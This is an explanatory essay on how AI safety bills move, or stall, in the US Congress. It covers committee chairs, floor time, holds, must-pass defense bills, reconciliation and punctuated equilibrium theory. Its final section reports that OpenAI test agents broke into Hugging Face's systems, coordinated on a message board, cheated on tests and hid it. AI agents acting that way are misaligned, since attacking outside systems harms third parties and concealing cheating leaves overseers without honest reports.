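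When committee jurisdictions overlap, a bill has more people to satisfy, and sponsors can draft with this in mind. Obernolte and Trahan probably cut the number of committees with a claim on their bill by leaving out workforce programs and cyber threat sharing. The choice of enforcer matters for the same reason. Hawley and Blumenthal would put testing in the Energy Department, while the Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department and its AI safety researchers. Stan reports that the main fight in the Senate negotiations was over who would run the safety tests. That choice is partly about expertise, but it also decides which senators will supervise the tests for years afterward.

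Once a committee has a bill, its chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the floor. A chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a markup. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce, cancelled an AI markup planned for the weeks before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one after all, but by the end of the month his talks with Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were going so badly that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, Everett and Gold reported.

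House members can bypass a committee chair with a discharge petition, which forces a bill onto the floor if 218 representatives sign it. They must first wait until the bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days, roughly the days the House meets. For a bill introduced in late July of an election year, that wait can take most of the time left in that Congress. In the Senate, the majority leader can put a bill on the calendar without sending it to committee, so a chair's opposition matters less there if the leader wants the bill.

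Democrats will chair every committee from January, so Cruz will lose this power. The new chairs may favor AI legislation but still refuse to move a particular bill, especially one that would override their own states' laws.

### Floor time in the House

Committees approve many more bills than the House votes on, and the Speaker and the majority leader decide which ones reach the floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

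The day before, ten representatives, three of them Republicans, had asked House leaders to act on AI. Their letter followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and warnings from AI company staff. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, quotes them as saying that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson had just signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. On the day of the letter, the House passed its data center energy bill with only three votes against. House leaders had chosen a popular bill about electricity costs over contested ones about safety, so lack of time can't have been the main obstacle.

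Johnson, a Republican, has warned against rules that would "smother American innovation", but Democratic leaders have also kept bipartisan technology bills off the floor. In July 2022 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it would override stronger protections in California, and the House never voted on it. The FRONTIER Act would also displace a California law, and Democratic leaders will again control the floor in 2027.

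Hakeem Jeffries of New York, whom House Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, will also have to make time for investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) collects Democrats' promises, including Jeffries's pledge of a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia. House committees can issue subpoenas without the consent of the Senate or the president, so oversight will probably start well before any safety law could pass. It may compete with legislation for staff and hearing time, but it can also produce evidence that helps a bill.

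### The House Rules Committee

Before the House debates most contested bills, the Rules Committee writes a resolution that sets the length of debate and decides which amendments members may offer, and the House must adopt it. The majority party traditionally holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats. No frontier safety bill has reached this step, but the 2025 moratorium did, as part of a reconciliation bill. The resolution for that bill allowed no floor amendments, so representatives never voted on the moratorium by itself.

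This power could settle the dispute over preemption. Suppose the FRONTIER Act came up for debate in the House, and Jacobs and Maloy wanted to replace its preemption ceiling with the floor in their own outline. If the committee allowed their amendment, a simple majority could adopt it. If it did not, members who preferred a floor would have to vote for the bill with its ceiling or against it.

House leaders can skip the Rules Committee for bills with wide support by suspending the rules. Members then debate for 40 minutes, can't offer floor amendments, and need two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill, the same share needed to override a veto. Democrats would therefore need about 30 votes from Republicans, whose president opposes regulation.

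### Holds and the 60 votes in the Senate

The Senate passes most of its bills by unanimous consent, meaning that a senator asks to pass a bill without a roll call and nobody objects. A senator who plans to object usually tells the party leader in advance, and this warning is called a hold. Mark Warner's AI safety bill failed to pass by unanimous consent in the fall of 2026 because a Republican objected. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the IRS, passed the Senate and went on to the House, Belmore reported.

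One objection forces the majority leader to use the slow 60-vote procedure, but it can't defeat a bill for good. The Senate can't vote on a motion to end debate until the second day after it is filed, and if the motion passes, opponents can use up to 30 more hours. They can often do this twice, first over whether to take up the bill and then over the bill itself. A single determined opponent can take up a week or more of floor time that the leader also needs for judicial and other nominations and for government funding. A bill that 70 senators support may still fail if the leader would rather spend the week on something else.

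No frontier safety bill has reached the 60-vote stage. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in September but did not get one. Hawley would be an obvious candidate to join the 56 Democrats, and Roll Call describes him as at odds with much of his party and the White House on AI. The other three Republicans needed to reach 60 votes are harder to identify. Cruz and Thune negotiated over a power to block releases, which suggests that senior Republicans could accept strong duties in some form. But their draft also preempted state laws, and some Democrats would reject it for that.

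### Agreement between the chambers, and the president

To agree on a single text, the House and Senate can send amendments back and forth, or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise that each chamber then accepts or rejects whole. Senators can filibuster the compromise too, so a bill may need 60 votes again after the House has changed it. No AI safety bill has reached this stage, but the proposals already conflict, since the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would override state laws and the SAFE AI Act would leave them in place.

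A bill can stall even when one party controls both chambers. Democrats held both in 2022, when the House committee approved the privacy bill. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and is now its senior Democrat, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak and did not take it up.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If Congress adjourns within that time and prevents the bill's return, the bill dies unless he has signed it. President Trump has not had to decide on a frontier safety bill. Solender reports that in September Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

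A president's opposition can stop a bill long before it reaches the White House, because congressional leaders seldom want to use a week of floor time, and ask their members for a difficult vote, on something the president will veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) connects the lack of consensus in September with Trump's opposition. Democratic leaders' incentives will change in January, when they may want a veto on the record before the 2028 election. That would bring an AI safety bill to a vote sooner but would not make it much more likely to become law.

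### The dispute over a select committee

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a way around the slow committees. On November 19, during the contest for Senate majority leader, he wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen asking for a plan on the first day that would support outside evaluation of models, address cyber and biological risks, and hold companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also asked senators to consider a Select Committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. In the House, Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders.

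Senate Democrats want to act quickly on AI but are still debating how, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The case for a select committee is that AI now falls under commerce, energy, defense, intelligence and the courts, and no existing committee has the staff or time to follow it closely. The case against is that senators would spend the first months of 2027 on membership, staff and jurisdiction, while existing bills could go straight to markup. Creating the committee would take a resolution, which opponents could filibuster.

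The committee's effect would depend largely on whether it could write legislation. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, it would add no veto point, but any bill it recommended would still have to go through the chairs who control such bills today. If it could send bills to the floor itself, those chairs would lose power and have good reason to resist.

The House has faced this problem before. In 2007 Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the new committee got no power to write bills. The 2009 climate bill came out of Energy and Commerce and died in the Senate. The House select committee on competition with China also lacked the power to write bills, but in March 2024 its two leaders introduced the bill to force the sale of TikTok. Energy and Commerce, which had jurisdiction over the bill, approved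 it unanimously two days later, and the House passed it the following week.

In 2023 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties took a less formal approach, holding nine closed forums on AI for senators. In May 2024 they published a roadmap asking the existing committees to write the laws, but no frontier safety law followed. To do better, Hickenlooper's committee will need either legislative power or the support of the Commerce chair.

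### How often AI bills become law

In a poster at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin also identify committees as the main obstacle and recommend dedicated AI committees. They sorted 150 AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 by outcome. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and one failed. Another 89, or 59.3 percent, stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 13 reached a floor calendar but went no further, and 14 expired.

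These numbers add up to 146. The total comes to 150 only if the four bills that passed or failed count twice, once as a group and once separately, which may be what happened.

Khan and colleagues define an "action rate" as the share of bills that either passed or failed, and report a rate of 4.23 percent for AI bills, against 6.25 percent for all bills. The AI figure is hard to reconcile with the published counts, since four bills out of 150 is 2.7 percent, and four is not 4.23 percent of any whole number of bills. Three out of 71 or six out of 142 would give that rate, but neither matches those counts. An average of separate yearly rates could also produce it, though the researchers don't describe one.

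The 2.7 percent figure puts AI bills even further below 6.25 percent, but the sample is small. Even if the true rate for AI bills were 6.25 percent, about one in 25 samples of 150 would contain four or fewer such bills. The dataset also ends in August 2025, seven months into a two-year Congress, so some of its bills still had more than a year to pass.

The share of bills that become law is a better comparison, because a failed vote changes nothing. By that measure, AI bills do about as well as others. Three of 150 AI bills became law, or 2 percent, while Congress enacted 274 of more than 15,000 bills of all kinds in 2023 and 2024, or a little under 2 percent. With only three successes, the true rate for AI bills could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.7 percent. The data show that Congress passes very few bills of any kind and that bills usually fail in committee, but not that Congress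 treats AI bills worse than others.

The 13 bills that stopped on a calendar are more informative about AI. If the four bills that passed or failed also went through committee, then 17 bills cleared committee, and about three-quarters of those stopped for lack of floor action. Committees stop more bills, but leaders stop most of the bills that clear committee, much as they did in the summer of 2026.

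Khan and colleagues also report that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Of the 12 characteristics they tested, only the number of sponsors had a p-value below 0.05. Its p-value was 0.027, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 2.7 percent of the time if the number of sponsors had no effect. With 12 tests, the usual Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which this result misses by a wide margin. The researchers mention the correction, but the p-values they list seem to be uncorrected. If none of the 12 characteristics had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 28 percent.

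The categories may also have created the result. If the model counted the 26 bills that saw no action as not stalled, it would treat the most neglected bills, which probably had few sponsors, as successes. The finding is therefore no reason for the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act to stop recruiting colleagues, and both bills need votes from both parties to pass the Senate.

Any count of bills also misses laws that pass inside other laws. A stand-alone House bill to create a national AI initiative did not become law in 2020, but Congress put its contents into that year's defense authorization, a must-pass bill. A count of bills would record the original as a failure. The FRONTIER Act now borrows its definition of artificial intelligence from the resulting statute. Duplicates also lower the passage rate, since the House and Senate often introduce the same bill separately and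 only one of the two can be enacted. A bill that passes only after being introduced in three successive Congresses counts as two failures and one success.

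## How must-pass bills carry technology law

Congress enacts a good deal of technology law by adding it to bills on other subjects. Every year it passes a defense authorization and, often late, the bills that fund the government. A measure included in one of these doesn't need its own markup, floor time, 60 Senate votes or presidential signature. Members vote on the whole package, and few will vote against a bill that authorizes military pay because of a clause on AI.

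Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator values the defense bill at 10 without an AI provision and at 8 with it. On the floor, the senator chooses between the package, worth 8, and no defense bill, worth 0, and so votes yes. A negotiator with the same preferences can delete the provision before anyone votes, and does so because 10 is better than 8. Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill gets it past opponents on the floor, but not past opponents among the few people who write the final text.

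### Who decides what goes in

Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, interviewed ten people, mostly congressional staff, about how Congress adds unrelated measures to omnibus spending bills, which combine several spending bills. Party leaders make the final choice, but they rarely add a measure without approval from the committees that handle its subject. That approval usually takes a "Four Corners" agreement among the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber.

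Those four always include two Democrats and two Republicans, so Republicans will still have a say over every add-on after they lose the chairs in January. Ted Cruz could keep an AI provision out of a package if he stays on as the senior Republican on Senate Commerce.

Leaders receive far more requests than they can grant. The staff said a measure has a better chance if it has already had hearings, its sponsors have lobbied for months, and it won't lose the package any votes. Each of the four negotiators may also insist on one large item that the others dislike. A strong safety duty could get in this way if one of them made it their top priority. Reynolds and Hanson also cite an earlier study by Glen Krutz, who found that the bills leaders put into packages were more likely to have faced opposition and obstruction. Both accounts can be right, because a package is most useful for a bill that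 can't pass alone, provided its opponents aren't among the negotiators.

The negotiators can also remove what a chamber has approved. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a rule to its defense bill requiring companies to notify the government of certain technology investments in China. Patrick McHenry, then the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, opposed it, and the final bill left it out. Congress enacted rules on such investments two years later, in another defense bill. Grossman (2012), in *Tricameral Legislating*, found that conference committees increasingly removed provisions that both chambers had passed and added others that neither had.

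Passing a law this way may also reduce public support for it. Curry's *Congressional Processes and Public Approval of New Laws* describes two survey experiments in which people approved of a law less when they knew that Congress had used unorthodox procedures to pass it. The effect was strongest among partisans already inclined to oppose the law, the voters most likely to want it repealed.

### How much law passes this way

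The political scientist Barbara Sinclair used the term "unorthodox lawmaking" for passing bills without some of the usual steps, such as markup in a single committee, an open floor debate and a formal conference. Bills inside packages often skip several of these steps. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) counted "hitchhikers", bills that become law as provisions of other bills, and found that more Senate bills pass as parts of House laws than on their own.

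Closed procedures don't necessarily produce partisan laws. The political scientists Curry and Lee traced 621 important laws from 1987 to 2016 and found almost no relationship between skipping committees and a party-line vote on passage. Restrictive floor procedures were more closely associated with party-line votes. Of the laws with the most unorthodox floor process, 56 percent in the House and 52 percent in the Senate passed on a party vote, so nearly half still had broad support.

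Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, also looked at all laws that passed by recorded vote from 1973 to 2016. On average, 66 percent of the House minority party voted for the landmark laws. They also listed 254 priorities that majority parties had set since 1985. The majority got nothing on 49 percent of them and most of what it wanted on only 20 percent. According to the University of Maryland, where Lee taught, the majority clearly succeeded without support from the minority party's members and leaders in only ten cases, or 4 percent.

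The voting figures cover only bills that became law, so they leave out partisan bills that died in the Senate and can't show that packaging makes bills bipartisan. The list of priorities is better evidence because it includes the failures. It gives Democrats little reason to expect that they can pass an AI law in 2027 without Republican help.

### The annual defense authorization

Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than six decades, and one committee aide told Reynolds and Hanson that it was arguably the last annual authorization that must pass. It now also carries much other legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including a State Department authorization, an intelligence authorization, a water projects act and a forest management act.

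The National AI Initiative Act, the main federal statute on AI policy, became law as part of a defense bill. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced the act in March 2020. The House added it to its defense bill for fiscal 2021 that July, and it stayed in the text that both chambers approved in December. Trump vetoed the defense bill, objecting that it would rename bases that honored Confederate officers and did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021.

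Congress probably would not have overridden a veto of the AI act alone. Few members would have spent the last week of the year on a research bill, and Republicans had little reason to defy their own president over one. But the act was also easy to attach to a must-pass bill because it placed no duties on AI developers. It created an advisory committee and a White House office to coordinate AI research, and it required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The act also authorized more than $6 billion over five years, but Congress still had to provide the money in later spending bills.

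The same defense bill included the much more demanding Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their true owners to the Treasury, with criminal penalties for willful violations. Defense bills can therefore place duties on private business. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement by regulation, without any change to the statute.

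### The chip export controls for fiscal 2027

Export controls on AI chips, proposed in three bills, have come closer to passage in 2026 than any frontier safety bill. The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment.

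A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In July 2026, backers of the three new bills tried to add them to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as a new escalation in the rivalry with China. Opponents asked for a defense bill without them. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

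The outcome then depended largely on Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs Senate Banking, the committee with jurisdiction over export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree. He approved the three bills on December 3, shortly before leading a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang about the diversion of chips to China. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, took part in smuggling, which the company denies.

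House Republicans released the final text on December 8. It runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters, 2026). Nobody will amend it much at that stage. As of December 9, neither chamber had passed it, and the president still has to sign it. A former Biden official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, though it would still ban exports of several important tools. If the Blackwell ban lapses after 18 months, it will end around the middle of 2028.

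The case shows that a large company and the White House can lose this fight a year after winning it. But these controls had advantages that a safety law would lack. They concern a foreign rival, they extend a licensing system the Commerce Department already runs, and a scandal that week made it awkward for members of Congress to side with Nvidia.

### Spending bills and expiring statutes

Congress must fund the government every year, or many agencies close. It often combines the year's spending bills into one package in December or later, which gives sponsors a second chance to pass proposals that were left out of the defense bill.

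The federal law that most resembles incident reporting for AI passed as part of a must-pass bill. Negotiators left the cyber incident reporting measure out of the defense bill in late 2021, and Congress put it in a spending package in March 2022. The act requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. However, the duty takes effect only when the government issues a final rule, and the responsible agency missed the October 2025 deadline. A reporting law for AI developers would take effect sooner if the statute itself set out the duty, as California's does.

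A spending bill can also limit how an agency uses its money, usually for one year. Since December 2014 Congress has forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on blocking state medical marijuana laws, and it has had to keep renewing the ban. A similar limit could protect state AI laws from federal lawsuits or stop an agency from enforcing a federal AI law, but it can't directly place a duty on a developer.

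Bills that renew expiring statutes can also carry unrelated provisions. The 2018 law that renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's programs also created an agency to finance investment in developing countries. These bills are less dependable vehicles, because Congress can pass a short extension with nothing attached and put off the argument. A sunset date in an AI law, such as the one in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would create another such vehicle, and both sides could use the renewal to rewrite the law.

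### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes with 51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The Senate limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it.

The Byrd rule keeps non-budget policy out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the Senate parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid.

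In August 2022 Democrats tried to use reconciliation to cap the price of insulin at $35 a month for patients on Medicare and those with private insurance. The Medicare cap survived because Medicare is federal spending. The parliamentarian advised that the private insurance cap broke the Byrd rule, and only 57 senators voted to keep it, three short of the 60 needed. A safety duty on AI developers looks much more like the private insurance cap, since its purpose is to change what companies do and it has little effect on the budget. The same rule explains why Republican senators rewrote the 2025 moratorium as a condition on federal money. *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (Kohler, 2025) describes that change.

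Fees are the most likely way to include AI safety measures in a reconciliation bill. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act imposed a charge on oil and gas companies for methane emissions above a set level, both to raise money and to discourage leaks. Congress could similarly charge the largest AI developers a fee to pay for federal testing, and perhaps a higher one for models that no outside auditor had examined. A larger gap between the two rates would make it easier to argue that the revenue was incidental to the policy. A later majority could also use reconciliation to undo the fee, as Republicans did in 2025 to postpone the methane charge to 2034.

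Democrats could use reconciliation to pass a bill through the Senate without Republican votes in 2027 or 2028, but Trump could still veto it.

### Which parts of a safety law could travel this way

A federal standards body would be the easiest provision to attach to a must-pass bill because it has a close precedent in the 2020 act and would not regulate anyone. The House Science Committee also approved a bill by Jay Obernolte in June 2026 to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The measure would still need agreement from Senate Commerce.

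Testing AI models for national security risks also fits the defense bill well. The bill already authorizes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs every year, and the department's laboratories have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Money and authority for voluntary tests could pass with little trouble. Requiring developers to submit their models would meet more resistance, because it would bind private companies and the committees that oversee commerce would claim jurisdiction.

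Sponsors can avoid some of that dispute by writing reporting rules as terms of military contracts. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). This approach keeps the subject with the Armed Services committees, but a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon would owe no reports. A general duty to report incidents has good precedents in the cyber and corporate ownership laws, but Congress debated both ideas for years before attaching them to must-pass bills.

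The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also asks for safety and legal limits in the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Those limits would apply to the Defense Department's own conduct, not to commercial releases. An early version of the bill did include another safety-related provision. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in 2026. Rival developers may need such an exemption to agree on safety limits without risking a lawsuit.

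A power to license or block domestic releases would probably not survive negotiations. The two Republican negotiators could choose a defense bill without it, which most of their party would prefer. The export controls show that Congress will restrict sales of AI technology through a defense bill, but those restrictions fall mainly on Chinese buyers, while release licensing would also restrict what American companies could offer at home.

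Liability provisions have a worse record in must-pass bills. Trump said he would not sign the 2020 defense bill unless it repealed Section 230, and Congress overrode his veto. Changes to liability law also fall under the Judiciary committees, set trial lawyers against businesses, and affect the budget too little to qualify for reconciliation under the Byrd rule.

Broad preemption has already failed in both a reconciliation bill and a defense bill. It has no natural budget effect, which makes it a poor fit for reconciliation, and in a defense bill it needs the support of Democratic negotiators, whose party includes most defenders of California's and New York's laws. Narrow preemption is more plausible. If Republicans made it their one major demand and Democrats asked for audits and incident reports in return, the package would look much like the FRONTIER Act. A few negotiators could settle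 it in December without either chamber debating it separately.

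## Why policy stands still and then changes quickly

Pivots and veto players explain why most laws stay as they are, but not why a law that has been stuck for ten years sometimes changes in one. In the worked example with AI safety rules, a disaster shifted the president from 1 to 5 on the strictness scale, and nothing in the model accounted for the shift. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain such shifts in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the name of their theory, punctuated equilibrium, from paleontologists who argued that species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. A punctuation is a short burst of large policy change after a long period of little change.

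Congress reformed Social Security, the federal pension program, in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes over the next decade, as Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) recount in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*. Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman both asked for further changes, members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, and committees in both chambers approved legislation. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. After inflation, spending grew 3 percent in the fiscal year before the law, then 25 percent and 37 percent in the next two.

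### How attention turns into change

The theory starts from the fact that Congress and the president can deal with only a few of the thousands of issues pending at any time. They leave the rest to small groups of specialists, usually some committee members, agency officials and the companies or organizations with the most at stake. Baumgartner and Jones call such a group a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it. A policy monopoly needs an institution with authority over the issue and a policy image, meaning a widely accepted idea of what the issue is about. For years, Americans associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, and the specialists who ran nuclear policy faced little outside interference.

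As long as people accept the image, most outsiders stay away, and the specialists respond to complaints with small adjustments. This negative feedback works like a thermostat. The monopoly weakens when opponents persuade people to see the issue differently, as opponents of nuclear power did by drawing attention to accidents and environmental damage. Politicians who had left the subject to experts then felt entitled to a say, and most newcomers to an issue want to change something.

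American government also gives critics many places to press their case. A group that loses in one congressional committee can go to another committee, a court or a state legislature. Each success attracts more press coverage and more politicians, who bring further coverage. During this positive feedback, a fairly small event can cause a large change in policy.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) uses federal crime policy as its example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled after adjusting for inflation between 1969 and 1972. Later the three measures stopped moving together and specialists took over the issue again, but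 the new programs remained. The researchers can't say which measure drove the others, because each affected the rest.

Attention can change a legislator's vote without changing what the legislator values. A senator who dislikes burdening a growing industry may also think that companies should answer for damage they cause. That senator opposes an AI safety bill when the debate is about growth but may support it when the debate is about damage. In the spatial model, this looks like a move along the strictness scale. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, object that the work of Krehbiel and Tsebelis leaves out the earlier stage in which people define an issue and decide how much it matters. The two approaches are compatible, though, because attention can move the pivots, and the pivots still decide whether a bill passes.

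### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why attention to a problem often produces no new policy. It describes three streams that run largely independently: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when someone joins all three during a brief "policy window". The proposal usually has to exist already, because the window may close before anyone can write one. Some windows open on a schedule, as when an election brings in new leaders or a statute is about to expire.

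In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events had more effect on policy when an organized group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for work on earthquake safety and could point to each new earthquake. Hurricanes had fewer such advocates, so Congress talked mostly about relief after them.

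### How researchers measure uneven change

To test the theory, researchers collect yearly changes in many policies and look at how they are distributed. If governments adjusted steadily to events, the changes would form a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues examined yearly changes in 60 categories of the federal budget from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, more budgets hardly moved, more rose or fell sharply, and fewer changed moderately.

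Kurtosis measures this shape. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. The table shows two invented programs over ten years.

| Program | Yearly changes in percent | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +1, −1, +3, −3, +4, −4, +5, −5, +7, −7 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Uneven | 0 in eight years, +10 in one, −10 in one | 20 | 5.0 |

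Both programs have an average change of zero and a variance of 20. For the uneven program, the two large changes each contribute 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers, so the average over ten years is 2,000. Dividing by the variance squared, 400, gives 5. The same calculation for the steady program gives 672.8 divided by 400, or about 1.7. Raising distances from the average to the fourth power gives the extreme years the most weight, which is useful here but also lets a few odd observations dominate the result.

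Jones and colleagues examined 15 American data sets with 305,486 observations, covering news coverage, hearings, elections, stock prices, laws and budgets. Changes in all of them were more uneven than a bell curve would predict, and the unevenness grew with the effort needed to reach a decision. One committee chair can call a hearing, but a statute needs approval from both chambers and usually the president. The researchers call this effort institutional friction and compare it to the friction between the plates of the earth's crust, which stick while pressure builds and then slip suddenly. Institutional friction therefore delays change and makes it larger when it comes.

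Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues found the same rise from early to late stages in Belgium and Denmark, two parliamentary systems that should respond to voters more easily than the American one. Comparing stages within one country is a good test because every stage faces the same wars, recessions and inventions, so differences between hearings and budgets must come from the institutions.

Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a debate over whether L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to extreme values, measures what the theory describes. Kaplaner and Steinebach (2022), in *Why We Should Use the GINI Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, prefer the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. The Gini coefficient for the sizes of the changes in the table is 0.28 for the steady program and 0.80 for the uneven one, where two years account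 for all the change.

Epp and Baumgartner controlled for several quirks in budget data that could also produce fat tails, and found only small differences (*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*). A more serious problem is that pooled data lose each program's history, so they can't show that attention caused the jumps. Krehbiel's model also predicts long stability and then large shifts, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that attention is the cause therefore comes more from histories like those of nuclear power and crime than from fat tails.

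### What the theory can't predict

Punctuated equilibrium theory explains the pattern of policy change but doesn't predict when a particular policy will change or in which direction, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues concede. They reply that seismologists can't date the next earthquake either, though they know how often large ones happen compared with small ones. They add that models of steady change look accurate only until the first sudden shift. They admit that their theory has become vaguer as researchers have extended it to more subjects.

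The reply is fair for 60 budget categories over half a century, but it is less useful for a single law. It does imply that a long quiet period is poor evidence about the size of the next change. A forecaster should expect either very little change or a lot, and give moderate outcomes less weight than instinct suggests. The theory gives no reason to expect the change to favor the people who worked for it. In Europe, groups defending immigrants' rights won cases in national courts, and their opponents then used European Union institutions to limit the effect of those victories. Wider attention to AI could likewise lead to strict federal duties, or to weak federal duties with broad preemption of state law.

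Party polarization may make periods of little policy change last longer and sudden changes come less often. *Measuring the Stasis* uses data on the federal budget and public laws to argue that polarization does this by adding friction to policymaking.

### The shocks of 2026

Before the summer of 2026, federal policy on frontier AI had some features of a policy monopoly. Companies wrote their own safety policies, a Commerce Department office tested models with the companies' cooperation, and many politicians saw AI mainly in terms of economic growth and competition with China. The monopoly was incomplete, since California and New York had already passed their own laws.

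In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organization METR, gave the details at a Senate hearing in September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

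The break-in meets most of Birkland's definition, but it killed nobody and the details came out over several weeks. It mattered mainly as a sign of what could happen next, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told the senators that such incidents were "warning shots".

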